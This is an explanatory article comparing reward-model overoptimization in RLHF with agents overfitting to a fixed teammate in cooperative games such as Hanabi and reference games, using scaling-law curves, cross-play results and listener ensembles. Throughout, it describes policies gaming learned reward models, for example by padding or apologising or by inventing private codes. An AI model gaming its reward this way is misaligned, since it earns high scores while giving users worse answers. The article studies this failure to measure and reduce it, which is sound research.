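# Is reward-model overoptimization a case of overfitting to a fixed partner?

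## What are the two failures being compared?

Reward-model overoptimization is a failure in the training of language models, the programs behind chatbots. Developers want a language model to give answers that people find good, but nobody can write a formula for "good". So they train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. If they adjust it far enough, the scores keep rising while the answers get worse.

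Overfitting to a partner is studied in a different field, research on agents that play cooperative games. An agent that has practised with one teammate can do very well with that teammate but very badly with an equally skilled stranger.

### Training a reward model from preferences

The first failure arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever received a high reward. The rules of a board game determine the reward, but there are no such rules for a request like "explain my lease to me", so RLHF uses a reward model instead.

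Its raw material is comparisons. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, sets out how these choices become a score. The reward model is a language model with a small extra layer on top, which turns a prompt x and an answer y into one number, r(x, y). The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons, then converts the gap between two such numbers into a probability:

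P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two answers with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the network to make people's actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log σ(r(x, chosen answer) − r(x, rejected answer)), averaged over all the comparisons.

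The formula depends only on differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 3 is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers. A more serious limitation is that the comparisons constrain the network only around the kinds of answer that people compared. The network will score any text, including text unlike anything in its data, for which nobody has checked the scores.

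### Training a policy against the reward model

Next the developers freeze the reward model and train the language model, which from here on is the policy, written π. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes that answer more or less likely in future. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey, give the usual objective as an average score minus a penalty. With λ for the strength of the penalty, training maximises

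E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The reference policy π_ref is usually the instruction-following model from which training started. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Researchers can estimate it by sampling answers from π and averaging the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's probability under π and its probability under π_ref. Identical policies have a divergence of zero. If π is ten times as likely as π_ref to produce each of its usual answers, the divergence is log 10, or about 2.3. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model had some training, where its scores are most reliable.

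Best-of-n sampling also optimises against a reward model, but without further training of the policy. The policy generates n answers to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest score. A larger n selects more strongly for a high score.

The reward model gives the proxy score. Developers care about the true reward, meaning how good the answer is by the standard the reward model was meant to capture. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how optimising a fixed, learned reward model almost always raises the proxy score but raises the true reward only for an initial period. Overoptimization is the period after that, when performance often starts to fall.

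The flaws can be quite silly. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) documents a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. A policy can raise its score a lot by exploiting a flaw like that without becoming more useful. Lambert mentions long, confident answers that help nobody, and repeated rare words that happen to raise the score.

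### The first careful measurement

People who trained language models knew about the effect before anyone had measured it properly. Measuring it was expensive because it takes fresh human judgements at every stage of training, and very many of them when the differences are small. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and treated its scores as the true reward. This gold reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They trained proxy reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels and kept the rest for validation. They could then optimise a policy against a proxy and check its gold reward at any point.

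Most of their runs used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters, and a few used one with 6 billion. They used both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, and turned off the KL penalty in the reinforcement learning runs except when studying the penalty itself.

In nearly every setting the gold score rose, peaked and came down while the proxy score went on climbing. Simple curves fitted the gold score well. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one, and set the starting gold score to zero. The fitted curves are:

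- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α determines how quickly the gold score improves at first, and β determines how quickly that improvement erodes. Each method has its own values of α and β.

Take best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.25, round numbers picked for easy arithmetic. The peak lies at d = α/2β = 2, where the gain is α²/4β = 1. At d = α/β = 4 the gain has gone, and beyond that the answers are worse than before anyone optimised anything. (The paper's caption to its chart of predicted maximum scores prints α/2β, which is the position of the peak and not its height.) For best-of-n the divergence follows directly from the number of samples, as KL = log n − (n − 1)/n, so the example translates into actual effort:

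| d | KL divergence | Answers sampled per prompt | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

With these coefficients, the whole gain would be lost only after sampling 24 million answers to a question, which few people do. But the curve did fit data beyond the range used to choose its form. Gao and colleagues chose the form from data up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment out to n = 60,000, and it still fitted.

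The curve for reinforcement learning falls more gently. Setting its slope to zero gives a peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain falls to zero at d = e^(α/β), about 2.7 times as far out. For best-of-n the ratio is 2. The formula probably fails very near the start, where it implies an infinite slope, as the paper acknowledges. Comparing the two methods at equal d is misleading because reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence for the same effect, good or bad. They look much more alike on a plot of gold score against proxy score.

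The position of the peak depends mostly on the reward model. Larger proxies had smaller β, so the damage came later and more slowly. More preference data also helped once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons; below that, the proxies barely beat chance. The size of the policy made surprisingly little difference. The 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Only two policy sizes were compared, but the result suggests that the reward model determines how far optimisation can safely go.

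The KL penalty did not measurably improve the best gold score available at a given divergence. It made training settle at a smaller divergence, which is roughly the effect of stopping early. According to the paper, this finding may be sensitive to the training settings.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to the policy's answers moving away from the data on which the proxy was trained. For instance, if longer answers were always better within that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Random error in the proxy is not enough to cause the fall. They show that if the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then selecting for a higher proxy score always raises the gold score, though by less than the proxy score rises.

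On that diagnosis, it matters somewhat that the proxy stays frozen. The fitted curve implies that the final gold score would be higher by β · d · log k if developers replaced the proxy at k evenly spaced points with a reward model trained on fresh judgements. This calculation assumes that the coefficients stay constant and that the distances can be added together, and the paper did not test its prediction.

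One example in the paper uses the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When a 12-million-parameter proxy picks the best of 10 answers, it chooses "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From 100 answers, it chooses a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, which has a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. But from 30,000 answers, it chooses a remark about potholes with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Scores on single questions are noisy, and the clean curves appear only in averages over many questions. The pothole answer is also a reminder that the gold reward model is a network with errors of its own. The experiment measures how one learned model's scores diverge from another's, and the paper acknowledges the further gap between any set of labels and what people really want.

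Work from 2025 and 2026 still finds the pattern, with newer models and other kinds of scorer. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on medical questions against a fixed judge, a language model that grades answers against a list of criteria. Quality, as scored by a stronger judge not used in training, peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. In *Cooper* (2025), a policy trained on mathematics against a static reward model dropped from 58% to below 52% accuracy on test problems around step 120, just as its training reward jumped to nearly 1.0. Because a mathematical answer is right or wrong, this decline does not depend on the choice of gold model. Wang and colleagues collect further cases from methods that train no separate reward model.

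Newer evidence is somewhat more favorable to the KL penalty. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) finds that well-tuned training with the penalty stays stable in settings where training without a reference policy drifts and overoptimizes. This need not contradict the 2022 result, because a penalty that holds the policy near its starting point keeps it on the rising part of the curve, as early stopping does.

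### Self-play and the lever game

The second failure occurs in cooperative games, where all players receive the same reward. J(π¹, π²) is the average reward that two policies earn together. In self-play, one learning algorithm controls both players and adjusts both policies to maximize J. Self-play produced superhuman programs for chess and Go, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In cooperative games it has a weakness, which Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) demonstrate with a very small game in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*.

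Two strangers each choose one of ten levers without communicating. If they choose the same lever, they earn a point; otherwise they earn nothing. With ten identical levers they can only guess, for an average of 0.1. If one lever is changed to pay 0.9, it becomes the fairly obvious choice for a person, because it is the only lever a stranger could single out too. Self-play never learns to choose it. The two policies train together, so they can settle on any of the nine levers that pay a full point, and they score 1.0 in training. Another pair, trained from a different random start, settles on another lever and also scores 1.0. When one agent from each pair is matched with the other, they usually choose different levers. If each run settles on one of the nine at random, the average score is 1/9, or about 0.11.

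Each agent's choice of lever is sound. It is a convention, one of several equally good ways to coordinate, and it works only because both sides follow it, as with driving on the left. The training score of 1.0 was also genuine, but it measured how well the pair did together, not how well either agent would do with another partner.

A frozen partner has a fixed policy π², and training changes only π¹. The ideal result is a best response, the policy that earns the most reward against that particular π². In self-play neither partner is frozen, since both keep learning. But if self-play converges, each policy is a best response to the other, so freezing one at that point would leave the other with nothing to gain from more training. Either way, the finished agent fits one specific partner about as closely as it can.

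Cross-play tests whether an agent can work with others by scoring it with partners from separate training runs. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) defines cross-play as the score a policy earns with a novel partner in a given environment. Zero-shot coordination is the task of doing well with such a partner without practicing together. The same paper credits Hu and colleagues with the version of this task in which the new partner comes from the same learning algorithm with a different random start.

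### Hanabi, with agents and with people

Hu and colleagues then moved to Hanabi, a card game that people play. Players build one stack of cards per colour, in order, for a maximum of 25 points. They hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees everyone's hand except their own. They depend on a limited supply of hints about colour or rank, and on reading meaning into each other's moves, which leaves a lot of room for private codes.

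The baseline was the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), an established self-play method. One variant added an auxiliary task, predicting whether a card was playable or discardable. Other-play, the paper's remedy, changes training so that agents no longer benefit from a code that depends on particular colours. For each method, the researchers trained 12 agents, using four network designs and three random seeds, and had every agent play with every other.

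| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with auxiliary task and other-play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The four methods score within 0.2 points of each other in self-play but almost 20 points apart in cross-play, so the training score alone would not reveal the difference.

The agents' behaviour shows their private codes. One SAD agent hinted the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but a SAD agent from another run took the same hint as an instruction to play the second card. Three misplayed cards end the game, so two strong agents can average two and a half points when paired.

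Among agents trained with other-play, those with the simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly with partners from other training runs, but scores fell as the networks became more complicated and different strategies emerged. This seems at odds with Gao and colleagues' finding that a larger policy overoptimizes no more than a smaller one, though neither experiment was designed to settle whether network size matters.

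To test whether better cross-play scores carry over to human partners, the researchers recruited 20 members of a board-game club, who were familiar with Hanabi but not experts, and had each play one game with each of two bots. People averaged 15.75 points with the best other-play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent. Misplays ended 45% of the other-play games early, compared with 85% of the self-play games. On matched decks, the other-play agent won 15 of 20 comparisons, tied two and lost three. The test was small, and the researchers call the results preliminary.

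The self-play bot in that test was an agent from earlier work, not the baseline that scored 2.52. The researchers had picked it for its good cross-play. It scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. People still did badly with it, even though it had more or less passed the cross-play test. Partners with the same algorithm and network design may be too similar to show what an agent will do with a real outsider. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) raises this concern, along with the question of how robust these algorithms are to implementation details.

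The problem has since appeared in work on language models. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), the policies are short computer programs, and a critic judges whether each would coordinate well. The critic is told that at deployment every policy will meet an independently generated partner, not the one shown with it.

### Putting the two side by side

RLHF has something close to a cross-play test. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a set of human preferences in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against only the first. Initially, the policy improved on both reward models. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first stopped carrying over to the second. This resembles results in the Hanabi literature, with reward models in place of teammates.

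Lambert argues that "overfitting" is the wrong word for overoptimization. In overfitting, he says, a model memorises its training examples and its accuracy drops on held-out examples of the same task, whereas in overoptimization the policy really does get better at the proxy, but the proxy was never quite the right goal. Gao and colleagues instead treat overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. On that view, the proxy in ordinary overfitting is the score on a finite sample.

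Lambert's distinction is weaker when overoptimization is compared with overfitting to a partner than with overfitting to training examples. The SAD agents became very good at playing with one particular teammate, much as a policy becomes very good at scoring highly on one particular reward model. They did not memorise a list of Hanabi deals. His objection now rests only on a difference in the scores. A 24-point game of Hanabi is good whoever the partner was, whereas a bad answer may get a high proxy score.

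In this analogy, a frozen reward model plays the same role for a language model as a frozen partner does for a game-playing agent. In both cases, training fits the policy to one counterpart and rewards it for matching that counterpart's peculiarities. Overoptimization would then be the language-model version of high self-play and low cross-play, where the policy keeps scoring well with the counterpart it trained with but not by any other standard.

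Each half of the comparison has a precedent. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) uses the phrase "overfitting by the policy" in discussing how policies reach the unreliable regions of a reward model. *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018) reports that agents trained with the same partners "overfit to the behavior of their partners" and cannot cooperate with a new one. No author is known to have combined the two into one claim, so the comparison is a conjecture to test.

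## How much of the mathematics do the two training problems share?

Once the partner stops changing, a cooperative game becomes an ordinary learning problem for one agent. Training against a frozen reward model is also a problem for one agent, so much of the same algebra applies to both. The two problems differ in how well the training score measures the intended goal.

### Freezing the partner

Let π be the agent in training, μ its partner, and J(π, μ) the average reward the team receives. At each step, the game is in a state s, the agent picks an action a, and the partner picks an action b. The team then receives reward R(s, a, b), and the game moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a, b).

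Now freeze the partner. Its choices may still vary from turn to turn, but with fixed probabilities μ(b | s), like the roll of a die, and the agent can average over them:

- reward: R_μ(s, a) = Σ_b μ(b | s) R(s, a, b)
- next state: T_μ(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b μ(b | s) T(s′ | s, a, b)

The left-hand sides no longer contain the partner's action, which leaves a Markov decision process, the standard model of a single agent acting in an environment. Garrido-Merchán (2026) proves in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that the optimal policy in this process is exactly a best response to μ.

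One of the monograph's examples is a game with a single move each, in which both players receive the amount shown:

| | Partner plays 0 | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays 0 | 10 | −20 | 0 |
| Agent plays 1 | −20 | 6 | 0 |
| Agent plays 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

If the frozen partner always plays 0, the agent should play 0 and collect 10. If the frozen partner picks at random, the three actions are worth −3.33, −4.67 and 1.33 on average, so the agent should play 2. But an agent that has learned to play 2 will get nothing with a partner who always plays 0, when it could have had 10 by playing 0.

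Partners in real games also remember things, as when a Hanabi player's moves depend on earlier hints. If the partner has a finite memory that the agent cannot see, the agent still faces a single-agent problem, but a partially observable one, with the partner's memory as a hidden part of the state. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021) uses the same reduction, treating the other players as "part of the environment".

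The reduction fails if the partner is still learning, because R_μ and T_μ then change during training. It therefore applies to self-play only once both policies have stopped changing. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) carried out the reduction in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. They recorded people playing a simplified version of the cooking game *Overcooked*, trained a network to imitate them, built that network into the environment and trained an agent there.

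### The reward model's version

In RLHF, the policy maximises E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref). The prompt x is the state and the answer y is the action. The episode ends after one action, and there is no second player whose actions must be averaged over.

The KL penalty is the one term with no counterpart in J. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, give the exact solution for a simplified case with a single prompt. Written for any prompt, with λ as the strength of the penalty, it is

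π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / λ)

If two answers start out equally likely and one scores a point higher, the optimal policy at λ = 1 makes the higher-scoring answer 2.7 times as likely as the other. At λ = 0.1, the ratio is about 22,000. As λ approaches zero, the policy puts nearly all its weight on the top-scoring answer, so it approaches a best response to r. Bai and colleagues, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), used λ = 0.001 and suspected that the penalty was unnecessary. Their policies typically stayed below a divergence of 100, where the penalty subtracted less than a tenth of a point from the score.

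Penalty aside, both kinds of training maximise a function that depends on one fixed counterpart, often a learned network, and researchers can then test the policy with counterparts it never met. A short argument shows why the training score tends to flatter. Let F₀(π) be the policy's score with the training counterpart, and F̄(π) its average score over a family of similar ones. Let π₀ maximise F₀ and π̄ maximise F̄. Then F₀(π₀) ≥ F₀(π̄) and F̄(π̄) ≥ F̄(π₀). Adding the two and rearranging gives

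F₀(π₀) − F̄(π₀) ≥ F₀(π̄) − F̄(π̄)

The training counterpart overrates the policy fitted to it at least as much as it overrates a policy fitted to the average. This still holds if both objectives include the same KL penalty, because the penalties cancel.

The argument assumes that training finds the maximum, and it doesn't establish how large the effect is. It also remains valid if the true reward replaces F̄. This is a problem for the comparison because the inequality would hold whether the reward model's errors were specific to it or shared by every reward model anyone could train.

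### Two gaps

To separate those cases, take one policy's answers and average three quantities over them: the score r₀ from the reward model used in training, the mean score r̄ from several held-out reward models, and the true reward r*. Then

r₀ − r* = (r₀ − r̄) + (r̄ − r*)

Suppose a policy scores 3.0 on the training reward model and an average of 1.8 on the held-out reward models, while its true reward is 0.5. The training score overstates the true reward by 2.5. The first gap, between the training score and the held-out average, accounts for 1.2 of this, and the second gap, between the held-out average and the true reward, accounts for the other 1.3.

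Only the first gap resembles overfitting to a partner. The policy has learned to please one reward model in ways that don't work on the others, much as a SAD agent's private code means nothing to another SAD agent. The other 1.3 is undeserved credit from the held-out reward models too, and cross-play between reward models would never reveal it. A developer who closed the first gap completely could still be looking at a score of 1.8 for answers worth 0.5. (The split also has a form in terms of covariances between the reward models' errors, which is useful for ensembles.)

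The subtraction makes sense only if the reward models score on a common scale, and by default they don't. Bai and colleagues subtracted each model's mean score on a held-out set of several thousand samples, which removes differences in offset but not in spread. If one model's scores are spread twice as widely as another's, a gap will appear even where the two rank every answer identically. In their experiments, larger held-out models separated good policies from bad ones more sharply than smaller ones did, so the measured gap depends partly on the choice of held-out models. Also dividing each model's scores by their spread on the same samples would help.

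Another approach, used by Yang and colleagues, is to ignore the size of the gap and watch how it changes. The gap between their training judge and their stronger judge grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. They argue that a constant bias would shift a judge's whole curve up or down, so it couldn't make one curve fall while the other rises. They concede that the stronger judge could still mislead them if its errors changed along with the policy.

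The split-data experiment by Bai and colleagues measures something close to the first gap alone. They called the result inconclusive because both reward models might fail in the same way, and such a shared failure is the second gap. They also asked crowdworkers to compare versions of a later policy, and the reward model's predictions were much too optimistic. But a good part of the discrepancy came from the prompts, because the reward model had scored single replies to existing conversations, while the crowdworkers had held whole conversations with the policy. All three quantities need to be measured on the same answers, or a change of prompts will look like an error in the reward model.

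*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring both gaps. The researchers trained policies on medical and science questions against a verifier, a language model that checks each answer against a list of criteria. Three stronger models from different families then rechecked the answers against the same criteria. The researchers measured the share of criteria credited by the verifier since the last checkpoint that all three models rejected. With a weak verifier, this share rose over training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

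They then had strong judges compare answers without the criteria. Even after training with the strong verifier, judges using the criteria preferred the trained policy, while judges without them preferred the original model. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. So a better verifier shrank something like the first gap but left something like the second.

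The match is imperfect in two ways. First, the three checking models are better than the weak verifier as well as different from it, so some of that 65% comes from the verifier's general inaccuracy rather than a peculiarity that the policy found. Bai and colleagues' use of two halves of one dataset is a cleaner test of the first gap. Second, the judges working without criteria are language models, so their scores only estimate the true reward.

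### The second gap with human teammates

Coordination research also has a second gap whenever the training partners are all simulated and the real ones are people. For example, Hu and colleagues tested a self-play Hanabi bot with board-game players. It scored 23.99 with itself, 20.99 with bots from other random seeds and 9.15 with people. The first gap is 3.00 points and the second is 11.84, so a researcher who tested only cross-play would have found about a fifth of the total drop.

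Some of the 11.84 reflects skill, since casual players drop points with any teammate. But the other-play bot averaged 15.75 with the same people, so a different teammate could recover at least 6.6 of those points. (Each human average has a standard error of about 1.2.)

Carroll and colleagues designed their study so that both gaps could show up. They split their recordings of human play in two and fitted a human model to each half. They trained agents with the first model, then tested them with the second and with real people. The agent trained by reinforcement learning did much better with the second model than self-play agents did, but worse than an agent trained with the second model, because it had practised with a different partner. A planning agent that used the first model did badly with the second and often got stuck. It did well only when it had the exact model it was going to play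 with.

With real people, training on a human model still helped, but less clearly, and the model was much worse at predicting their behavior. A simulated cook can misrepresent people much as a reward model can, so the second gap alone doesn't distinguish RLHF.

### What the training score is worth

The rules of Hanabi determine the score and no partner can inflate it, so a team that scores 24 in self-play has earned all 24 points. The self-play bot's three results are all values of the same function J, evaluated with different partners. The bot would need no correction if its designers only wanted it to play with its training partner.

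A proxy score is never the goal, so deploying a chatbot together with the reward model that scored its answers highly would benefit no one. The 3.0, 1.8 and 0.5 in the earlier example come from different functions, and only the last measures what the developers want. In RLHF, the training score can be wrong even for the answers it was given to, whereas in coordination it is accurate but may not represent how well the agent does with other partners.

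This affects how much a wider choice of counterparts can achieve. Suppose an agent has to work with partners from some population. Training it on its average return over that population is training on the goal itself, and a second gap appears only if the simulated population differs from the real one. Averaging over reward models gives r̄, however many there are, and r̄ equals the true reward only if their errors cancel. (A reward model also takes no actions and has no payoff of its own, which is a separate difference.)

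### Is overoptimization a measurement problem?

Lambert objects to the word "overfitting" because of that difference. In *Lecture 9* of his course on RLHF, he says, "It isn't a generalization problem, but a measurement/metric problem." He notes that the policy's gains on the proxy also appear on the validation set.

He is right about prompts. A policy that has learned to pad its answers will also pad them for new questions, and the reward model will keep rewarding the padding.

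But the comparison with partners concerns generalization to new evaluators, not new prompts, just as the SAD agents had trouble with new partners, not new deals. The equivalent of cross-play for a language model keeps the prompts and swaps the reward model. Bai and colleagues' experiment is a test of this kind, and Lambert's own lecture presents it as a way of measuring overoptimization.

A toy problem from Zhu and colleagues completely separates the two kinds of generalization. It has effectively one prompt and three possible answers, with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Labellers compare the first answer with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the third answer has a 27% chance of winning that single comparison. If it wins, the reward model that best fits the data scores the third answer infinitely higher than the first, and a policy with no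 KL penalty always chooses the third answer and gets a true reward of zero.

There is only one prompt, so the policy can't have failed to generalize to new ones. But a second reward model, trained on fresh labels from the same process, would have a 73% chance of ranking the first answer above the third. The policy has overfitted, through the reward model, to a chance feature of one set of labels. Lambert's lecture lists a reward model's overfitting to its own training data among the sources of error.

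"Measurement problem" would be the right description if labellers in the example reliably preferred the third answer, perhaps because it is longer. Fresh labels would then reproduce the mistake, a second reward model would agree with the first, and the policy would pass the test while still giving a worthless answer.

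## What happens when the frozen partner itself supplies the reward?

In a reference game, two players see the same few images, but only one, the speaker, knows which is the target. The speaker describes it, the listener picks an image, and both win if the pick is right. If the listener is a frozen neural network and the speaker learns only from its responses, the listener is both a teammate and a reward model. Wang, White and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers*, trained speakers this way and then tested them with listeners they had not trained with. Their experiment is probably the closest thing to a direct test of the comparison between reward-model overoptimization and overfitting to a fixed partner.

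### One network in both roles

The listener has two encoders, networks that turn their input into a list of numbers. One encoder, f, handles images and the other, g, handles text. Given an utterance u, the listener assigns each image a probability according to how well the image's numbers match the utterance's:

L(t | u) ∝ exp(f(i_t) · g(u))

The researchers trained listeners on images with correct captions, then froze them. When the target is t and the speaker produces text u, the speaker's loss is −log L(t | u), so it learns to produce whatever text makes its listener most confident in the target.

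Suppose the team earns 1 for a correct pick and 0 for a wrong one. Averaging over the listener's picks, as with any frozen partner, gives an expected reward of exactly L(t | u), the probability that the listener picks target t given utterance u. Taking the logarithm doesn't change which utterance is best in a given game. The listener is therefore a learned network that scores a piece of text, as a reward model does. The loss has no KL penalty or other term to keep the speaker's language close to English.

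### New games and new listeners

The images came from ShapeWorld, a program that draws simple coloured shapes. Each game had three images with one shape apiece, so a listener that guesses is right 33% of the time. Each speaker and listener trained on 15,000 random games that no other network trained on. Every listener reached at least 92% accuracy on ordinary captions.

Wang and colleagues varied the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) available. In one condition the vocabulary was the 15 tokens that ShapeWorld captions use. In the other it was the full vocabulary of GPT-2, an early language model, with about 51,000 tokens. The results are averages over 10 random seeds:

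| | 15 tokens | About 51,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Own listener, training games | 99% | 98% |
| Own listener, new games | 90% | 94% |
| Held-out listener, training games | 80% | 37% |
| Held-out listener, new games | 80% | 36% |
| Share of the speaker's tokens that ShapeWorld captions use | 100% | 1% |

With the large vocabulary, the speaker's score fell 4 points on new games and another 58 with a held-out listener, to about chance. The speaker had learned to describe images it had never seen rather than memorising its training games, since it still did well on new games with its own listener. But the descriptions were useless to anyone except that listener. The held-out listener scored only 37% even on the training games.

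A researcher who checked only new games, the counterpart of Lambert's validation prompts, would have found nothing wrong.

Restricting the vocabulary didn't remove the problem entirely. The 15-token speaker still lost 10 points when paired with a new listener, even though all the listeners had trained on every word it could say.

### Confidence in unfamiliar words

Wang and colleagues blame the listener's overconfidence. Given gibberish, a well-calibrated listener would assign each of the three images a probability of about a third. They measured confidence using entropy, which is zero when the listener puts all its probability on one image and log 3, or about 1.10, when it spreads its probability evenly. A single listener had very low entropy even on utterances that contained no ShapeWorld tokens.

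That measurement is a little circular, because the unfamiliar utterances came from speakers trained to make a single listener confident. Random strings of tokens would have been a fairer sample. But the diagnosis fits the other results and has a plausible mechanism. Most of the 51,000 tokens never occur in a listener's training captions, so training never adjusts the numbers that represent them. They keep their random starting values, which differ between listeners. Some of those values will happen to match red shapes very well, and a speaker that searches through enough tokens will find them. For another listener, the same token will point to some other image or to none in particular. The paper doesn't go into this much detail, but it reports that its listeners agreed on ordinary captions and generalized differently outside them.

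### Training with thirty listeners

The remedy was to train the speaker with a population of listeners and average their probabilities:

L(t | u) = (1/n) Σⱼ Lʲ(t | u)

Suppose a nonsense word makes each of three listeners 98% sure of a different image, one of which is the target, while "red circle" makes all three 95% sure of the target. If the speaker trains only with the listener that favours the target, the nonsense word is slightly better, with a loss of −log 0.98, or 0.02, compared with 0.05 for "red circle". If it trains with all three, the nonsense word gives the target an average probability of only a third, so its loss rises to 1.10, while the loss for "red circle" stays at 0.05.

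Wang and colleagues tried populations of 1, 10, 20 and 30, with different data and a different random start for each listener. As the population grew, the gap between training and held-out listeners narrowed, and speakers still did well on new games. With 30 listeners, 48.4% of the speaker's tokens came from the ShapeWorld vocabulary, up from 1%. (An appendix gives 51.6% for utterances from an ensemble-trained speaker. The two figures add up to 100, so one may be the other's complement, but it's about half either way.)

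They also tried a population that takes less compute, made by running one listener many times with dropout. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units, here 10%, so each run gives a slightly different answer. Averaging up to 30 runs did not help. Raising the dropout rate to 20% or 30% made no difference, and the averaged listener still gave confident answers to nonsense. The researchers found this somewhat surprising. One likely reason is that all the runs use the same weights, including the same accidental values for unfamiliar tokens. Averaging helps only if the listeners make different errors, and whether the models in an ensemble do is also the main question about reward-model ensembles.

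The speaker did well with held-out listeners, but its English still wasn't good. About half of its tokens were irrelevant to the task, and it tended to repeat the relevant ones. Wang and colleagues also used GloVe, a standard set of word vectors, to measure how far its words were in meaning from the correct captions. Summed over the whole utterance, the average distance fell from 13.03 with one listener to 10.37 with thirty. For the first word alone, which repetition can't distort, it fell only from 8.72 to 8.52, less than the spread in either figure. The evidence that communication became more accurate is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the language became more natural.

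Other researchers have since used the same precautions. *Color Overmodification Emerges from Data-Driven Learning and Pragmatic Reasoning* (2022) gives its speaker an internal listener that averages several networks, and scores the speaker with a separate one.

### Language drift that other listeners accept

Researchers call this kind of change language drift. Training for success at a task moves a system away from the natural language it started with or was meant to produce. A system that has drifted doesn't always fail with new listeners.

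Wang and colleagues took their design from *Learning to refer informatively by amortizing pragmatic reasoning* (White, Mu and Goodman, 2020). White and colleagues divided their data so that separate listeners trained the speaker, decided when to stop training, and gave the final score. They used a 15-word version of ShapeWorld and a game in which people had described patches of colour, with a vocabulary of about 1,400 words. In the colour game, the speaker scored 94% with the held-out listener, higher than the descriptions people had written, but its wording was less typical of people than an ordinary captioning model's.

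White and colleagues conclude that the language drifted but did not overfit to the training listener. They don't know whether people would understand it. A second network may score the first network's descriptions above human ones because the two networks share biases that people lack, and only a test with people would reveal this.

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, ran such a test. Their game had two cartoon scenes, so guessing gives 50%. They used one fixed listener in two roles. In the first experiment it only tested speakers that had trained with another listener, one that learned along with them. In the second it supplied the reward. Each cell below gives the speaker's success with the fixed listener, then with people:

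| Speaker | Fixed listener only tests | Fixed listener supplies the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Captioning model fine-tuned with a KL penalty | 77% / 69% | 81% / 75% |
| Captioning and the game learned together | 71% / 71% | 80% / 68% |
| Reranker, product of experts | 81% / 81% | 93% / 86% |
| Reranker, noisy channel | 84% / 86% | 88% / 87% |

When the fixed listener was used only for testing, its score for the speaker that learned captioning and the game together matched human success exactly. Once the listener supplied the reward, its score rose by 9 points and human success fell by 3. With 400 human judgements per speaker, the 3-point fall could easily be chance, but the resulting 12-point gap is too large for that. This looks like a small case of overoptimization, with people in place of a gold reward model.

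With the other speakers, people's success rose along with the listener's score, though it rose less for the first reranker. The rerankers can only choose among 20 sentences written by a frozen captioning model, so, like the speaker with 15 words, they have little room to invent a private language.

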